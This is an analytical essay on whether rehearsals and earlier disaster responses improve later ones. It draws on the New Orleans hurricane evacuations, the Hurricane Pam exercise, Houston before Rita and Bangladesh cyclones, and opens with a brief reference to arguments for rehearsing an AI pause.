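# Whether a first response to a hazard makes the next one better

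## The claim that a first response prepares the next, and the conditions for it

Disaster response is what governments, hospitals, emergency services and companies do when a storm, an epidemic, a dangerous technology or some other hazard threatens people. Most of them will face the same kind of hazard more than once, so a first response is also a rehearsal for the next, even if nobody intended it to be. Some rehearsals are planned simulations, called exercises, which range from a discussion around a table to a full-scale drill. Others are real events, such as the evacuation of a city before a hurricane. Emergency managers generally assume that rehearsal improves later performance, and they spend a good deal of money on that basis. In 2026 the same assumption appeared in an argument about artificial intelligence.

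Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, made the argument in the middle of that year. Grace wrote that having done something once generally helps a great deal in doing it later, so nobody should be trying the most important action in the world for the first time when it counts. That action was a pause in AI development, which Grace wanted early. Michael Dickens (2026) agreed in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* and added that a pause would be harder to bring about if people waited for AI to reach human level. The general claim does not depend on AI, so if it is true, it should also hold for floods and epidemics, where people have had many more chances to test it.

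In the online discussion of Grace's post, readers applied the claim to pandemics. One sceptic said it depends, because the politics of the measures against COVID-19 might have left the world no better prepared for a pandemic than it was in 2020. Others disagreed. One pointed out that people still remember how to adapt their lives to restrictions. Another thought that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that quickly developed and mass-produced COVID-19 vaccines, was bound to help as a model to improve on. The same commenter proposed that a first attempt helps a later one if people can learn from it, it leaves lasting infrastructure behind, and they can test how good the learning and the infrastructure are. The sceptic thought a second attempt goes better only if the public sees the first as effective, fair and worthwhile.

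### What would count as evidence

These conditions are not based on established theory. They come from a few forum commenters who measured nothing, and the one who proposed the three doubted that a longer list would be of much use. Still, each condition, unlike the claim alone, gives an investigator something to look for in the record of an actual event.

Learning is a change in what responders know or plan that someone can trace to the rehearsal. Tracing it is hard. After many exercises and disasters, somebody writes an after-action review, a structured account of what worked, what failed and what should change. Such a review is evidence that people noticed a fault, but not that they fixed it. Showing that they fixed it requires evidence that the organisation rewrote the procedure or retrained its staff, and that the staff then followed the new procedure in the next emergency. In the 2023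 version of its emergency manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) makes carrying out an exercise's recommendations a separate component of its exercise programme, alongside running exercises.

Lasting infrastructure means the laws, organisations, trained staff, stocks and equipment that a rehearsal leaves behind and that still work when people next need them. Evidence for it has to date from long after the rehearsal, but if the infrastructure was also created long afterwards, its link to the rehearsal can be hard to establish. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) describes two floods in the Piura region of Peru, which killed 366 people in 1998 and 159 in 2017, although more people lived in the area by then. New national bodies for civil defence and risk reduction helped in 2017. But Peru founded them in 2011,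 thirteen years after the first flood, so it is not obvious how much of the improvement was due to the experience of 1998.

Testability is how well anyone can check, before the next event, that the learning and the infrastructure are real. In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, Brian Jackson of the RAND Corporation (2008) explained that the usual checks count inputs such as plans, stocks and training. A response without these will probably go badly, but counting them doesn't show whether the system will work. One of Jackson's examples is a plan to bring in supplies that relies on a single road and a single source of vehicles. Jackson proposed measuring "response reliability" instead, by mapping the parts of the response, listing what could break, estimating how likely each breakdown is and how much it would impair the response, and checking whether the plan has a way around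 it. Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, later tried the method on after-action reports from real incidents.

The best evidence of testability would be a forecast of performance that the event then confirms. COVID-19 came close to providing such a test, because the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their preparedness for pandemics, had appeared in October 2019. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the scores with COVID-19 deaths per head in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, and the result depended on the date of the comparison. Early on, countries with higher scores had more deaths (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). By the end of 2020 the correlation had vanished, and by July 2021 it was −0.55,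 the direction expected of a valid index. Differences in recording may explain some of this inconsistency. The cross-country analysis *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries also record infections and deaths more completely.

Opinion surveys measure public acceptance, but what people do when officials next ask something of them is better evidence. The article *Behavioral Fatigue* cites many reports that fewer people comply with evacuation orders for wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides after several false alarms. Acceptance can also fall while learning rises, and the sceptic suspected that COVID-19 improved the science but worsened attitudes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on when to develop AI that surpasses people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar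 worry that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to accept a later one that would have been useful.

### What exercises, near misses and full events can rehearse

The sceptic also objected to the phrase "trial run" because nobody controls the conditions in a pandemic, which limits what anyone can learn from it. That is right about pandemics, but rehearsals vary a lot in how much control they allow, and the more controlled ones tend to be less realistic.

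WHO's *A practical guide for developing and conducting simulation exercises* (2018) divides exercises into four types. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an emergency in a low-stress setting, which suits questions about who decides what. A drill practises one function, such as an emergency call list, and uses the real equipment where it can. A functional exercise puts an organisation under time pressure with a simulated event, to see whether its parts coordinate. A full-scale exercise sends actual staff and equipment into the field. WHO warns that organisers generally lack the time or resources to test every part of a pandemic plan at once, and suggests that a series of small exercises may work better.

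Exercises mostly leave out the public. Nobody loses a month's income or an election because of a tabletop exercise, so exercises yield almost no evidence about public acceptance. The designers also choose the scenario, and a team can become good at that scenario but little else. In *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, Jackson and McKay want designers to start from the likely points of failure, so that the results apply to incidents quite unlike the simulated one. They aim to make it easier to judge transfer, which is the use of lessons from one event in a later, different event.

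A near miss is a real threat that triggers a response but does little or no damage, such as a hurricane that turns away after a city has evacuated. Responders get to practice things they cannot practice in an exercise, such as deciding to give a costly order, and they learn whether people obey. They do not get to practice rescue or repair.

People can draw opposite lessons from a near miss. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that organisations seem to learn from obvious failures but count near misses as successes, and so feel safer afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied household evacuation for a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur went on to make riskier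 decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The first reading seems to come easily. Californians who came through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake without much damage tended to expect later threats to be mild too, according to research summarised in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*.

A full event tests every part of the response, including the public's, but it also does its full harm. Responders do many things at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them worked. The experience also prepares people mainly for another event of about the same size. Kreibich and colleagues compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts, with each pair in the same place and an average of 16 years apart. In seven pairs the second event was much more severe than the first, and almost all of those second events did more harm, even where management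 had improved. In the Swedish city of Malmö, a cloudburst of a kind expected about once in 24 years caused about €6 million of damage. A few years later, in 2014, one expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers and caused about €66 million. One reason is that engineers build sewers, levees and reservoirs to withstand a certain load, and beyond it the protection fails. Another is that people give too much weight to the kind of event they have lived through, and managers usually act after a disaster instead of before one.

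### The counterfactual problem

Even if the second response goes better, the first helped only if the second would have gone worse without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, and the improvement usually has several rival explanations.

One condition is luck in how severe the second hazard is. Management improved between the two events in 71% of the pairs that Kreibich and colleagues studied, which seems to support Grace's claim. Twenty pairs also showed less harm the second time, but the second hazard was milder in ten of those and about the same in eight. In Jakarta, a typical case, floods killed 79 people in 2007 and 38 in 2013. Indonesia had set up a national disaster agency in between, and the city had mapped its flood risk, but the 2013 flood was also smaller. The researchers say they could not measure how much each cause contributed, because vulnerability alone had changed in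 only three pairs.

In the two remaining pairs, a worse hazard did less harm. On the Danube in Germany and Austria, the peak flow at one gauge rose from 7,700 cubic metres a second in 2002 to 10,100 in 2013, while damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. In Barcelona, flood damage fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018. The Danube case is more convincing, because Barcelona's second storm brought more rain in total but over 21 hours instead of 4, which may well have put less strain on the drains. The authorities spent about €3.6 billion on flood management between the Danube floods and about €136 million on structures in Barcelona, so neither success came from experience alone.

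Better forecasting and general progress could also explain why a second response goes better. Weather forecasts improved in Germany between 2002 and 2013, and some of that improvement would surely have come without the first flood. Kreibich and colleagues also cite an estimate that human vulnerability to climate-related hazards fell about 6.5-fold worldwide between the 1980s and the decade to 2016, which at a steady pace is roughly a threefold fall in 16 years. Some of the worldwide fall must be due to places learning from their own disasters, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to general progress. But a town that had learned nothing from its first response would probably also have done better the second time.

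Wealth also makes it hard to tell whether rehearsal improves a response, because exercises cost money and richer places can afford more of them. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem with the Global Health Security Index, which scores preparedness as a whole rather than rehearsals. The study compared 59 countries by excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends predict. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality. But advanced economies averaged about 58 points on the index and emerging ones about 47, and within each group the link was weaker and, in most years, not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the index may serve better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar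 countries.

Without an experiment, the most useful cases are probably those in which the second hazard was at least as bad as the first and researchers can trace a particular change from the first response to the second. Comparing these cases with a similar place that had no first response would also help, where one exists.

### Decay and upkeep

Even a rehearsal that teaches a good deal can be of little use by the next event because of decay, the loss of skill, stock, authority or attention in between. Attention seems to fade quickly. In *Identification of maladaptive behavioural patterns in response to extreme weather events*, a survey about the storm Vaia, which struck Italy in 2018, about 90% of respondents said they had taken some protective measure before the storm, and 31% said they had done so in the months after it. Part of that drop is sensible, since some measures, such as tying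 down garden furniture, are unnecessary in calm weather. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* followed residents of Florida and Texas for five years and found that their sense of personal risk declined over time. The researchers suspect that taking precautions may itself lower people's sense of risk and leave them less prepared for later storms.

Suppose a capacity, such as a corps of trained staff, shrinks by a fifth each year. This rate is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured it. After *n* years a share of 0.8ⁿ is left, which is about a third after five years, a tenth after ten, and 3% after 16, the average gap between the paired floods and droughts. The table shows how much more is left if new staff equal to 10% or 20% of the original number are trained each year.

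| Years since the rehearsal | No upkeep | Yearly upkeep of 10% | Yearly upkeep of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% | 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 55% | 100% |
| 16 | 3% | 51% | 100% |

With steady upkeep, the capacity settles at the yearly addition divided by the yearly rate of loss, so an addition of 10% against a loss of 20% holds it at about half its full level as long as the funding continues. Training twice as many people at the start, with no upkeep, delays the decline by only about three years. If a repeat exercise restored full capacity every three years, the capacity would fall to about 51% before each renewal.

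Real capacities decline less smoothly than this. Staff leave a few at a time, but a vaccine stock expires on a set date, a single budget can close an agency, and a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. A response that needs the law, the stock and the staff together can therefore fail even though most of its parts would still pass inspection.

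## New Orleans: four evacuations and one exercise, 1998 to 2008

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, inside a ring of levees that would trap the water if a hurricane pushed the sea over the top. The safest course before a big storm is to leave, and people in the region had to evacuate four times in ten years, before Georges in 1998, Ivan in 2004, Katrina in 2005 and Gustav in 2008. In July 2004 officials held an exercise, Hurricane Pam, on what they would do once the city was under water. When Katrina struck thirteen months later, Louisiana had practiced evacuation by car in two real storms and the aftermath of a flood in one planned exercise. The two kinds of preparation had very different results.

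### Leaving by car

Hurricane Georges killed about 600 people in the Caribbean in September 1998 and then headed for New Orleans, but veered east and came ashore at Biloxi, Mississippi. *Lessons Learned* (Eosco, Shafer and Keim, 2009) describes the evacuation as uncoordinated and chaotic. Each parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) had its own plan. Some parishes ordered people to leave and others did not, nobody coordinated the timing, and the roads clogged.

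The obvious remedy was contraflow, in which police reverse a motorway's inbound lanes so that all traffic flows out. The Louisiana State Police planned it for two short stretches and tried it in September 2004, when Hurricane Ivan approached the city after its winds had peaked at 170 miles an hour. More than half the residents of New Orleans left. Ivan then turned away from the city and hit Alabama, and New Orleans had hardly any rain.

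Because Ivan changed course, the evacuation protected nobody in New Orleans, but it was very useful as a rehearsal. The trade magazine Roads & Bridges lists what went wrong. Too many people drove west, the police fed cars into the reversed lanes inefficiently, and traffic from several evacuation routes converged on the same towns. Officials had no live traffic data, so they could not tell drivers what lay ahead. Louisiana's parishes now worked together, but the state had not made the same arrangements with its neighbours. Mississippi left Interstate 59 running in both directions, and a bottleneck formed that could have been disastrous if Ivan had stayed on course.

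The public complained a lot. The state police and the transport department set up a task force with outside consultants and academics, and announced a new plan just before the 2005 hurricane season. *Temporospatial analysis of Hurricane Katrina regional evacuation traffic patterns* (Wolshon and McArdle, 2009) dates the work to between the autumn of 2004 and the following spring. Under the plan, officials in Louisiana and Mississippi would reverse traffic on about 100 miles of interstate and restrict access to nearly 100 more. Drivers would lose most of their choices, because the police would decide which way each stream of traffic went and would keep people coming from further along the coast off the freeways needed to evacuate New Orleans.

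As Katrina approached that August, counters on six main roads in south-east Louisiana recorded more than 430,000 outbound vehicles in the busiest 48 hours. Most of the traffic around New Orleans cleared in 34 to 38 hours, rather than the 72 planners had assumed. Wolshon (2008), in *Empirical Characterization of Mass Evacuation Traffic Flow*, found a similar duration, 36 to 38 hours, at a counter west of the city. Traffic there had fallen to almost nothing about ten hours before landfall, so it seems that nearly everyone with a car who wanted to leave had already gone. Eosco and colleagues estimated that over a million people left, more than 80% of the region's population.

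The 72-hour estimate is a weak baseline, though. It came from studies that state and federal engineers did before the contraflow plan existed, and no full evacuation had tested it, so part of the gap may exist only because the estimate was wrong. Comparing Katrina with Ivan is better. Police reversed lanes on Interstate 55 for Katrina but not for Ivan, and the road carried about 24,000 more vehicles over 48 hours for Katrina, an increase of nearly 40%. At 2.5 people per vehicle, that is about 60,000 more people. Even this somewhat overstates the effect of contraflow, because Katrina was the more frightening storm and more people wanted to leave.

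Luck also helped. Wolshon notes that most people left on a weekend, when traffic was light, that no serious crash blocked a main road, and that the weather stayed good until shortly before the storm. The roads did not perform unusually well. On five of nine urban freeway segments, the busiest hour of the evacuation carried fewer vehicles than the busiest ordinary hour earlier that month, and setting up the contraflow slowed Interstate 10 for about two hours. Still, Wolshon reports that people mainly credit the traffic plan for the success, and the evidence fits. The link between the earlier evacuation and the improvement is unusually easy to trace, because officials identified particular faults in the Ivan evacuation, changed the plan to address them, and got a better result the next year in a worse storm.

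But one evacuation had not been enough practice. The plan that the police wrote after Georges failed when it was first used, for Ivan six years later. If Katrina had come in September 2004 and Ivan a year later, the response to Georges would now seem to have left Louisiana badly prepared for the next hurricane.

### The Hurricane Pam exercise

Georges also led to the exercise. In the autumn of 1999 Colonel Michael Brown of the state's emergency office called officials together to work out what would have happened if Georges had not turned. (The Michael Brown who led the Federal Emergency Management Agency, FEMA, during Katrina was someone else.) They concluded that a slow Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five-point scale, would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In August 2000 they asked FEMA to pay for a plan.

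*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate inquiry into Katrina, covers the next four years. FEMA did not respond to the request. A new director took it up in 2001, but the work stalled repeatedly because of budgets, the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security, and disagreements about its scope. The money did not arrive until March 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September.

Emergency managers normally write a plan, train people in it and then test it with an exercise. Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM ran the Pam exercise under contract to FEMA, told the Senate that the full sequence can take two and a half to four and a half years (the stages are in Beriwal 2006, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*). The planners had a few weeks, so they had the participants write the plan during the exercise.

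The state proposed 14 topics. FEMA officials thought this too expensive, and the state cut six, including evacuation before landfall. Several witnesses told the investigators that evacuation was also cut because other studies and plans already covered it, whereas almost nobody had planned for what would follow landfall. Wayne Fairley of FEMA recalled that the state felt its evacuation planning was adequate. The state had routes and maps, but these mostly help people with cars. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), Senator Susan Collins, the chair, said the state had also left out the possibility that the levees might break, as they did in Katrina, as well as overflow.

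In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state, parish and voluntary organizations met for an eight-day exercise. In the scenario, 10 to 20 feet of water covered New Orleans and 61,290 people died. One rule was that participants had to say where equipment such as a generator would come from, rather than assume it would turn up. Eosco and colleagues, drawing on a book by Christopher Cooper and Robert Block, report that local officials often answered by turning to FEMA's representatives, who said that contracts were in place. In an exercise, a promise like that counts as a resource, and nobody had to find out whether the contractor could deliver.

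IEM had a 120-page draft plan ready by 6 August, but the state wanted further sessions. It postponed one in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel expenses, about 1% of the more than $1.5 million FEMA committed to the whole project. According to Beriwal, about 100 officials met at the end of November to work on housing, shelters and medical care, but the session on transport was not held until the last week of July 2005.

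At that session, participants said that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies but were "less than 10% done with transportation planning" for buses and people. Joseph Matthews, who ran the city's emergency office, said that New Orleans had reserved local transit and school buses but lacked qualified drivers and had not finished negotiating with other companies. The group decided that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in position 50 hours before a landfall. That may have been far too few. A FEMA logistics official who had to plan for 75,000 evacuees a day estimated that the job would take 5,000 buses a day. IEM sent FEMA a hurried draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina's landfall.

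A month before the storm, the people responsible knew which part of the response was not ready and roughly how far from ready it was, so testability was not the problem. They had known of the need since at least May 2002, when FEMA published an estimate that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. They lacked someone with the money and authority to hire the buses.

### How the draft plans fared in Katrina

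Pam also produced forecasts, which Beriwal set beside the figures available in January 2006.

| | Pam's projection | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | about 60,000 |
| Schoolchildren displaced in Louisiana | 252,327 | more than 247,000 |
| Debris in Louisiana | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
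| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | about 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

The scientists predicted the physical damage well but were much worse at predicting what people would do. The evacuation figure refers to the 1.9 million residents and tourists in 13 parishes. Eosco and colleagues give Pam's assumption as 65% of the metropolitan area, which was also too low. The death estimate was too high partly because more people evacuated than Pam assumed, and partly because Katrina passed to the east of New Orleans, while Pam's imaginary storm hit the city directly. Katrina killed at least 1,836 people across all the affected states.

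Responders used much of the draft. One idea from the exercise was "lily-pad" rescue, in which crews leave people on the nearest dry ground and go straight back for more, while others take the rescued people onward. Another was large medical staging areas, where staff would examine people and decide what care they needed. The participants had chosen three universities as sites, and officials opened two of them after the storm. Beriwal says that almost 100,000 people passed through two such areas, including one that developed at the airport. Collins credited Pam with improving how the Louisiana National Guard positioned food and water. On the night of 28 August, staff at FEMA's headquarters went through the draft and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had started.

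The lily-pad method only partly worked. Crews rescued thousands of people and put them on dry ground, where some waited for days without food or water because no vehicles came. Participants in the July session had judged this part of the plan less than 10% done. The federal government had a contract with Landstar for evacuation buses. Facing South's *Why didn't the buses come?* (2006) repeats a Chicago Tribune report that Landstar did not ask its subcontractors what buses they had until 30 August, 18 hours after the storm hit. According to an account on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, roughly 20 buses were waiting at the first staging area at 1 p.m. on 31 August, and some 200 by midnight. The timetable from the exercise called for 600 to be in place early on 27 August, nearly five days before then.

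People without cars had fared no better before landfall. Newspapers used census data to count about 112,000 residents without access to one. The city ran a plan to take people to shelters of last resort, and officials had long urged residents to arrange rides with neighbours or fellow churchgoers. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* found that the general evacuation went relatively well, but that the governor and the mayor delayed a mandatory order until 19 hours before landfall, despite adequate warning 56 hours before. The contraflow had already been running since the afternoon before the order, so the delay probably mattered most to people who were undecided or needed help.

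The Senate investigators found that Pam had improved the response, but that it "could have been far better had Hurricane Pam been completed earlier". They also concluded that the agencies had applied far too few of Pam's lessons. They blamed Louisiana as well as FEMA, since the state could have provided the $15,000 itself.

The favourable half of that judgement comes partly from people with a stake in it. Beriwal thought Pam had saved lives, and Eric Tolbert, FEMA's director of response during the exercise, said things would have gone even worse without it. But the staging areas and the lily-pad rescues are in the draft plan, so there is also written evidence for the link. Cooper and Block wrote that evacuations in Louisiana improved markedly after Pam, but crediting Pam with that improvement looks wrong. The task force is a much better explanation, because the organisers had cut evacuation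 before landfall from the exercise, and the traffic jams during Ivan's evacuation came two months after it.

Contraflow was an easier task than a bus evacuation, so the different results after Ivan and Pam do not by themselves show that real events teach better than exercises. For contraflow, the state needed police, barriers and an agreement with Mississippi, and the evacuees supplied the vehicles, fuel and drivers. For a bus evacuation, somebody had to obtain the vehicles, fuel and drivers, and the city, the state and FEMA each had reason to think that this was partly another's job. Ivan did, however, give officials a political reason to act that Pam did not, because it left many voters stuck in traffic.

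### Gustav and the people without cars

After Katrina, the city and the state set up the system they had lacked for evacuating residents who could not leave by themselves. Under the City-Assisted Evacuation Plan, these residents could sign up by telephone, and the city gave out maps of 17 pickup points before each hurricane season. City buses would take people from these points to the main railway and bus station, where they would register and then board state coaches to shelters in northern Louisiana or neighbouring states, or to the airport. The city first used the plan at the end of August 2008, when Gustav crossed the Gulf towards Louisiana.

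The state again had too few buses. It had contracted for 700 coaches, but CBS News' *Officials Seek Lessons From Ike, Gustav* reports that only 311, or 44%, were delivered. Pacific Standard's *Mass Evacuation Worked in Rehearsal, But …* says the only contractor was Landstar, the same company as in 2005. Brian Jackson's example of a fragile plan also relied on a single source of vehicles. This time, though, state officials worked around the shortage by signing extra contracts and bringing in yellow school buses, which the National Guard drove. The U.S. Army counted about 400 Guard drivers. In July 2005 New Orleans had had buses but no drivers. The exercise had found that problem and Katrina had made it notorious, and the state had now fixed it by using the Guard.

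Before Gustav, nearly 18,000 people left the city on government buses and trains, according to the National Guard. Louisiana DOTD's *DOTD coaches safely evacuate, return citizens* (2008) gives the state transport department's count of about 26,000 people from several parishes on its coaches. Including those who drove, some two million left the Louisiana coast. The city's emergency director, Jerry Sneed, estimated that 97% of the population of New Orleans had gone. This was his estimate of his own operation rather than a count, but reporters found nothing like the crowds stranded in 2005.

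Officials also ordered the evacuation earlier. The new rule was to order everyone out if forecasters expected a storm of Category 3 or above to come near the city within 60 hours, and Mayor Ray Nagin gave the order about two days before landfall. The city opened no shelter of last resort. In 2005 it had used the Superdome, a sports stadium, as one, and thousands of people had been trapped there.

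Gustav killed 46 people in Louisiana and Katrina killed more than 1,600, but this comparison is a poor measure of the evacuation. Gustav weakened, came ashore about 90 miles south-west of New Orleans, and raised a surge of 8 to 12 feet, where forecasters had projected 20. The levees held, so most people would probably have survived even if they had stayed in the city.

The shelters were the weak point. Lucille Canty, 63, left by public transport with 21 relatives, and they were sheltered in a converted coliseum in Alexandria, about 220 miles away. It was clean when they arrived, but sewage later backed up to where the family slept, and Canty told Pacific Standard that it would be better to stay home next time. Other shelters had no showers or proper medical care, and the head of the state's social services department resigned. John Renne, who studied evacuation plans for the federal government,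 thought planners had spent three years on how to get people out and paid less attention to where they would go.

Oklahoma City sheltered Gustav's evacuees well because of what its officials had learned from an ice storm in December 2007. They had found that one big shelter served people better than several small ones, because helpers could work in one place and keep track of individual needs. For Gustav, they set up a single site in less than 24 hours. They expected about 400 people and received 1,800, and although some supplies ran short, they found more within hours. FEMA recommended the model to others. The lesson from the ice storm applied to the hurricane because the task, looking after a few thousand people without homes to go to, was nearly the same.

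The best evidence on public acceptance comes from a University of New Orleans survey, *City-Assisted Evacuation Plan Participant Survey Report* (Kiefer, Jenkins and Laska, 2009). It completed 364 interviews from a random sample of the 18,000 people who had registered for help. More than half of the registrants who evacuated had left without using the city's plan, usually with relatives, and many said they had signed up "just in case". Almost three-quarters of those who took part in the plan were satisfied and 15% were dissatisfied. Comments on the shelters were less favourable, with 72 negative and 54 positive, and people often complained that staff seemed not to want them there.

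Almost three-quarters also said they would evacuate for the next storm. Nearly a quarter said they would not, and some gave Gustav as a reason. The same share of the 18,000 bus and train passengers would be more than 4,000 people. The survey probably understates the problem, because it left out registrants who had not evacuated.

### The plan or the memory

Sneed said the response to Gustav succeeded mainly because people listened. That would mean memory mattered more than the plan, and some evidence supports this. About a million people had left the coast before New Orleans issued its mandatory order. An 82-year-old man whom the Coast Guard had lifted off a roof in 2005 told the Associated Press that he would not stay this time. In the university survey, some respondents said they left because they remembered Katrina.

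But more than 80% of the region had left before Katrina hit, so most people did not need the memory of Katrina to make them leave. For most households with a car, a good road plan and a frightening forecast had been enough. The improvement in 2008 was mainly among the rest, some of whom had been unable to leave in 2005 and some unwilling. The plan was probably the more important cause for people without transport, since they needed buses, and memory was probably more important for those who had chosen to stay, since they had to be willing to board. Nobody knows how large each group was, so the effects of the plan and of memory cannot be separated more exactly.

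Circumstances also helped the evacuation for Gustav in 2008. The storm came ashore a week after it formed, almost exactly where forecasters had projected five days earlier. By 27 August, five days before landfall, the state was already discussing the use of contracts for as many as 700 buses. Katrina, by contrast, crossed Florida only four days before it reached Louisiana. New Orleans also had fewer people to move in 2008, because many who fled Katrina had not returned.

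Officials' memories may have mattered as much as the public's. At a briefing in Baton Rouge on 26 August, the state police explained how they had changed the contraflow and the communications since Katrina. They also graduated a class of new officers four days early to have the extra staff, though no plan required it. People tend to take such steps when they remember what happened last time, so this kind of preparation is likely to fade as those officials retire.

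### Houston before Rita

Memories of one disaster can also mislead people in the next. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas less than four weeks after Katrina, people there had just watched New Orleans flood on television. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that more than 3.5 million people took to the roads of south-east Texas in four days, amid alarming news coverage and very few instructions from the authorities.

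The Texas plan required Houston, 50 miles inland, to wait until two million people on the coast had driven past. City leaders told residents to leave early anyway. People from suburbs well outside the evacuation zones also left. The zone map was new that year, so many residents did not know which zone they were in. The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* reports that officials opened the inbound lanes to outbound traffic more than a day after the evacuation began, because they first had to barricade over 100 ramps. Of the 139 deaths the state linked to Rita, 73 occurred before the storm reached Texas, including 23 in a bus fire and ten from the heat. CBS News puts evacuation deaths higher, at about 110. Rita missed Houston, and only a few people died in the storm itself.

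Texans seem to have learned from Katrina that people should get out. That is the right lesson for anyone the storm surge can reach. For families well inland, the road turned out to be more dangerous than the hurricane, and their cars delayed people leaving Galveston. Texas could have learned something more useful from Louisiana, that contraflow has to be ready months in advance, but four weeks was too short to act on it. Fear of another Katrina was not the only cause of the jam, since a confusing map and late contraflow would have caused trouble in any large evacuation. Leaving was not foolish given what people knew, because Rita was the most intense storm yet recorded in the Gulf.

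Texas officials learned more from Rita than from Katrina. When Hurricane Ike headed directly for Galveston and Houston in September 2008, they ordered out the coastal counties and a few low-lying parts of Houston, and told everybody else to "hunker down". The road from Galveston jammed at first, but many evacuees were north of Houston by late afternoon on the day before the storm. Sloan, an official who had worked through Rita, told KPRC television (2025) that evacuations were staged, calmer and far more effective by the time of Ike. Ike still killed 37 people in Texas. Telling most people to stay also requires an accurate surge forecast. Forecasters underestimated Ike's surge in Louisiana, where it reached about 15 feet, and some people who should have left did not.

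### The plan and the levees after 2008

Hurricane Ida came close to separating the effect of the plan from the effect of remembering Katrina. It struck Louisiana as a Category 4 hurricane on 29 August 2021, sixteen years to the day after Katrina and thirteen years after the city had last ordered everybody out. Ida made landfall only about three days after it formed. The 2008 plan needed a decision 60 hours before the storm, so the city would have had to order everybody out within about half a day of the first advisories. Mayor LaToya Cantrell said there was no time for a mandatory evacuation of the area inside the levees, and residents there either left by themselves or stayed. The levees held, although the whole city lost power. Ida did not test whether the assisted evacuation would still have worked, but it showed that a storm could arrive too quickly for the plan, which Gustav, with its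 week of warning, could not have shown.

The bus plan also needs constant upkeep because the list of people who need help goes out of date as they move, die or buy a car. Before Gustav, Red Cross volunteers phoned registrants to check the list, and people trying to register in the last days overwhelmed the phone lines. The regional transit authority later took over the list, using an automated system. Road capacity has been harder to improve. KFF Health News' *20 Years After Katrina, Louisiana Still Struggles With Evacuation Plans* reports that transport officials consider the methods used in Florida and Texas too expensive, because widening the shoulders of the main evacuation routes and their bridges would cost at least $1 billion.

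The rebuilt levees are the most substantial change that followed Katrina. According to Asteur en Louisiane's *La Nouvelle-Orléans étudie le renforcement de ses digues face aux risques climatiques* (2026), rebuilding them cost an estimated $14 billion. They protect the city against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the chance of at least one worse flood over 30 years is about 26%. In autumn 2026 the authorities were planning a three-year study, at about $3 million, of what it would take to protect the east bank of the Mississippi against a flood with a 0.5% yearly chance. That protection would lower the 30-year chance to about 14% if sea and ground levels did not change, but nobody has promised to pay for building it.

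The levees depend in turn on land outside them. *A shrinking strip of New Orleans marsh helps protect 1.5 million people* (Baurick, 2026) describes a narrow belt of wetland between Lake Pontchartrain and the Gulf that weakens the surge before it reaches the city. The belt is disappearing quickly, and a state project manager said that without it the levees would be much more likely to overflow or break. After several false starts, the state may begin a $101 million restoration of part of it in 2027.

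## Cyclones in Bangladesh and Odisha since 1970

People on the coast of Bangladesh hear cyclone warnings almost every year, while Louisiana had four chances in ten years to practise evacuating before a hurricane. Cyclones and hurricanes are the same kind of storm. The Bay of Bengal is shallow and narrows towards the north, so a strong cyclone can push a storm surge several metres high over the low islands and river mouths where millions of people live. Cyclone deaths have fallen so much since 1970 that Bangladesh is now a standard example of effective preparation.

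Accounts of these cyclones usually start with the one that struck East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) in November 1970. Forecasters tracked it by satellite and radar, but Haque (1997) writes in *Atmospheric Hazards Preparedness in Bangladesh* that no warning reached the coastal villages.

| Cyclone | Wind, km/h | People affected | People who moved to safety | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
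| Bhola, 1970 | 223 | over 5 million | under 1% | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| Gorky, 1991 | 225 | 10.8 million | over 350,000 in shelters | about 139,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 250 | 9 million | about 1.5 million | 3,363 to 4,234 |
| Amphan, 2020 | about 155, in India | 10 million | over 2 million | 26 |
| Remal, 2024 | about 110 | over 4 million | about 800,000 | about 20 |

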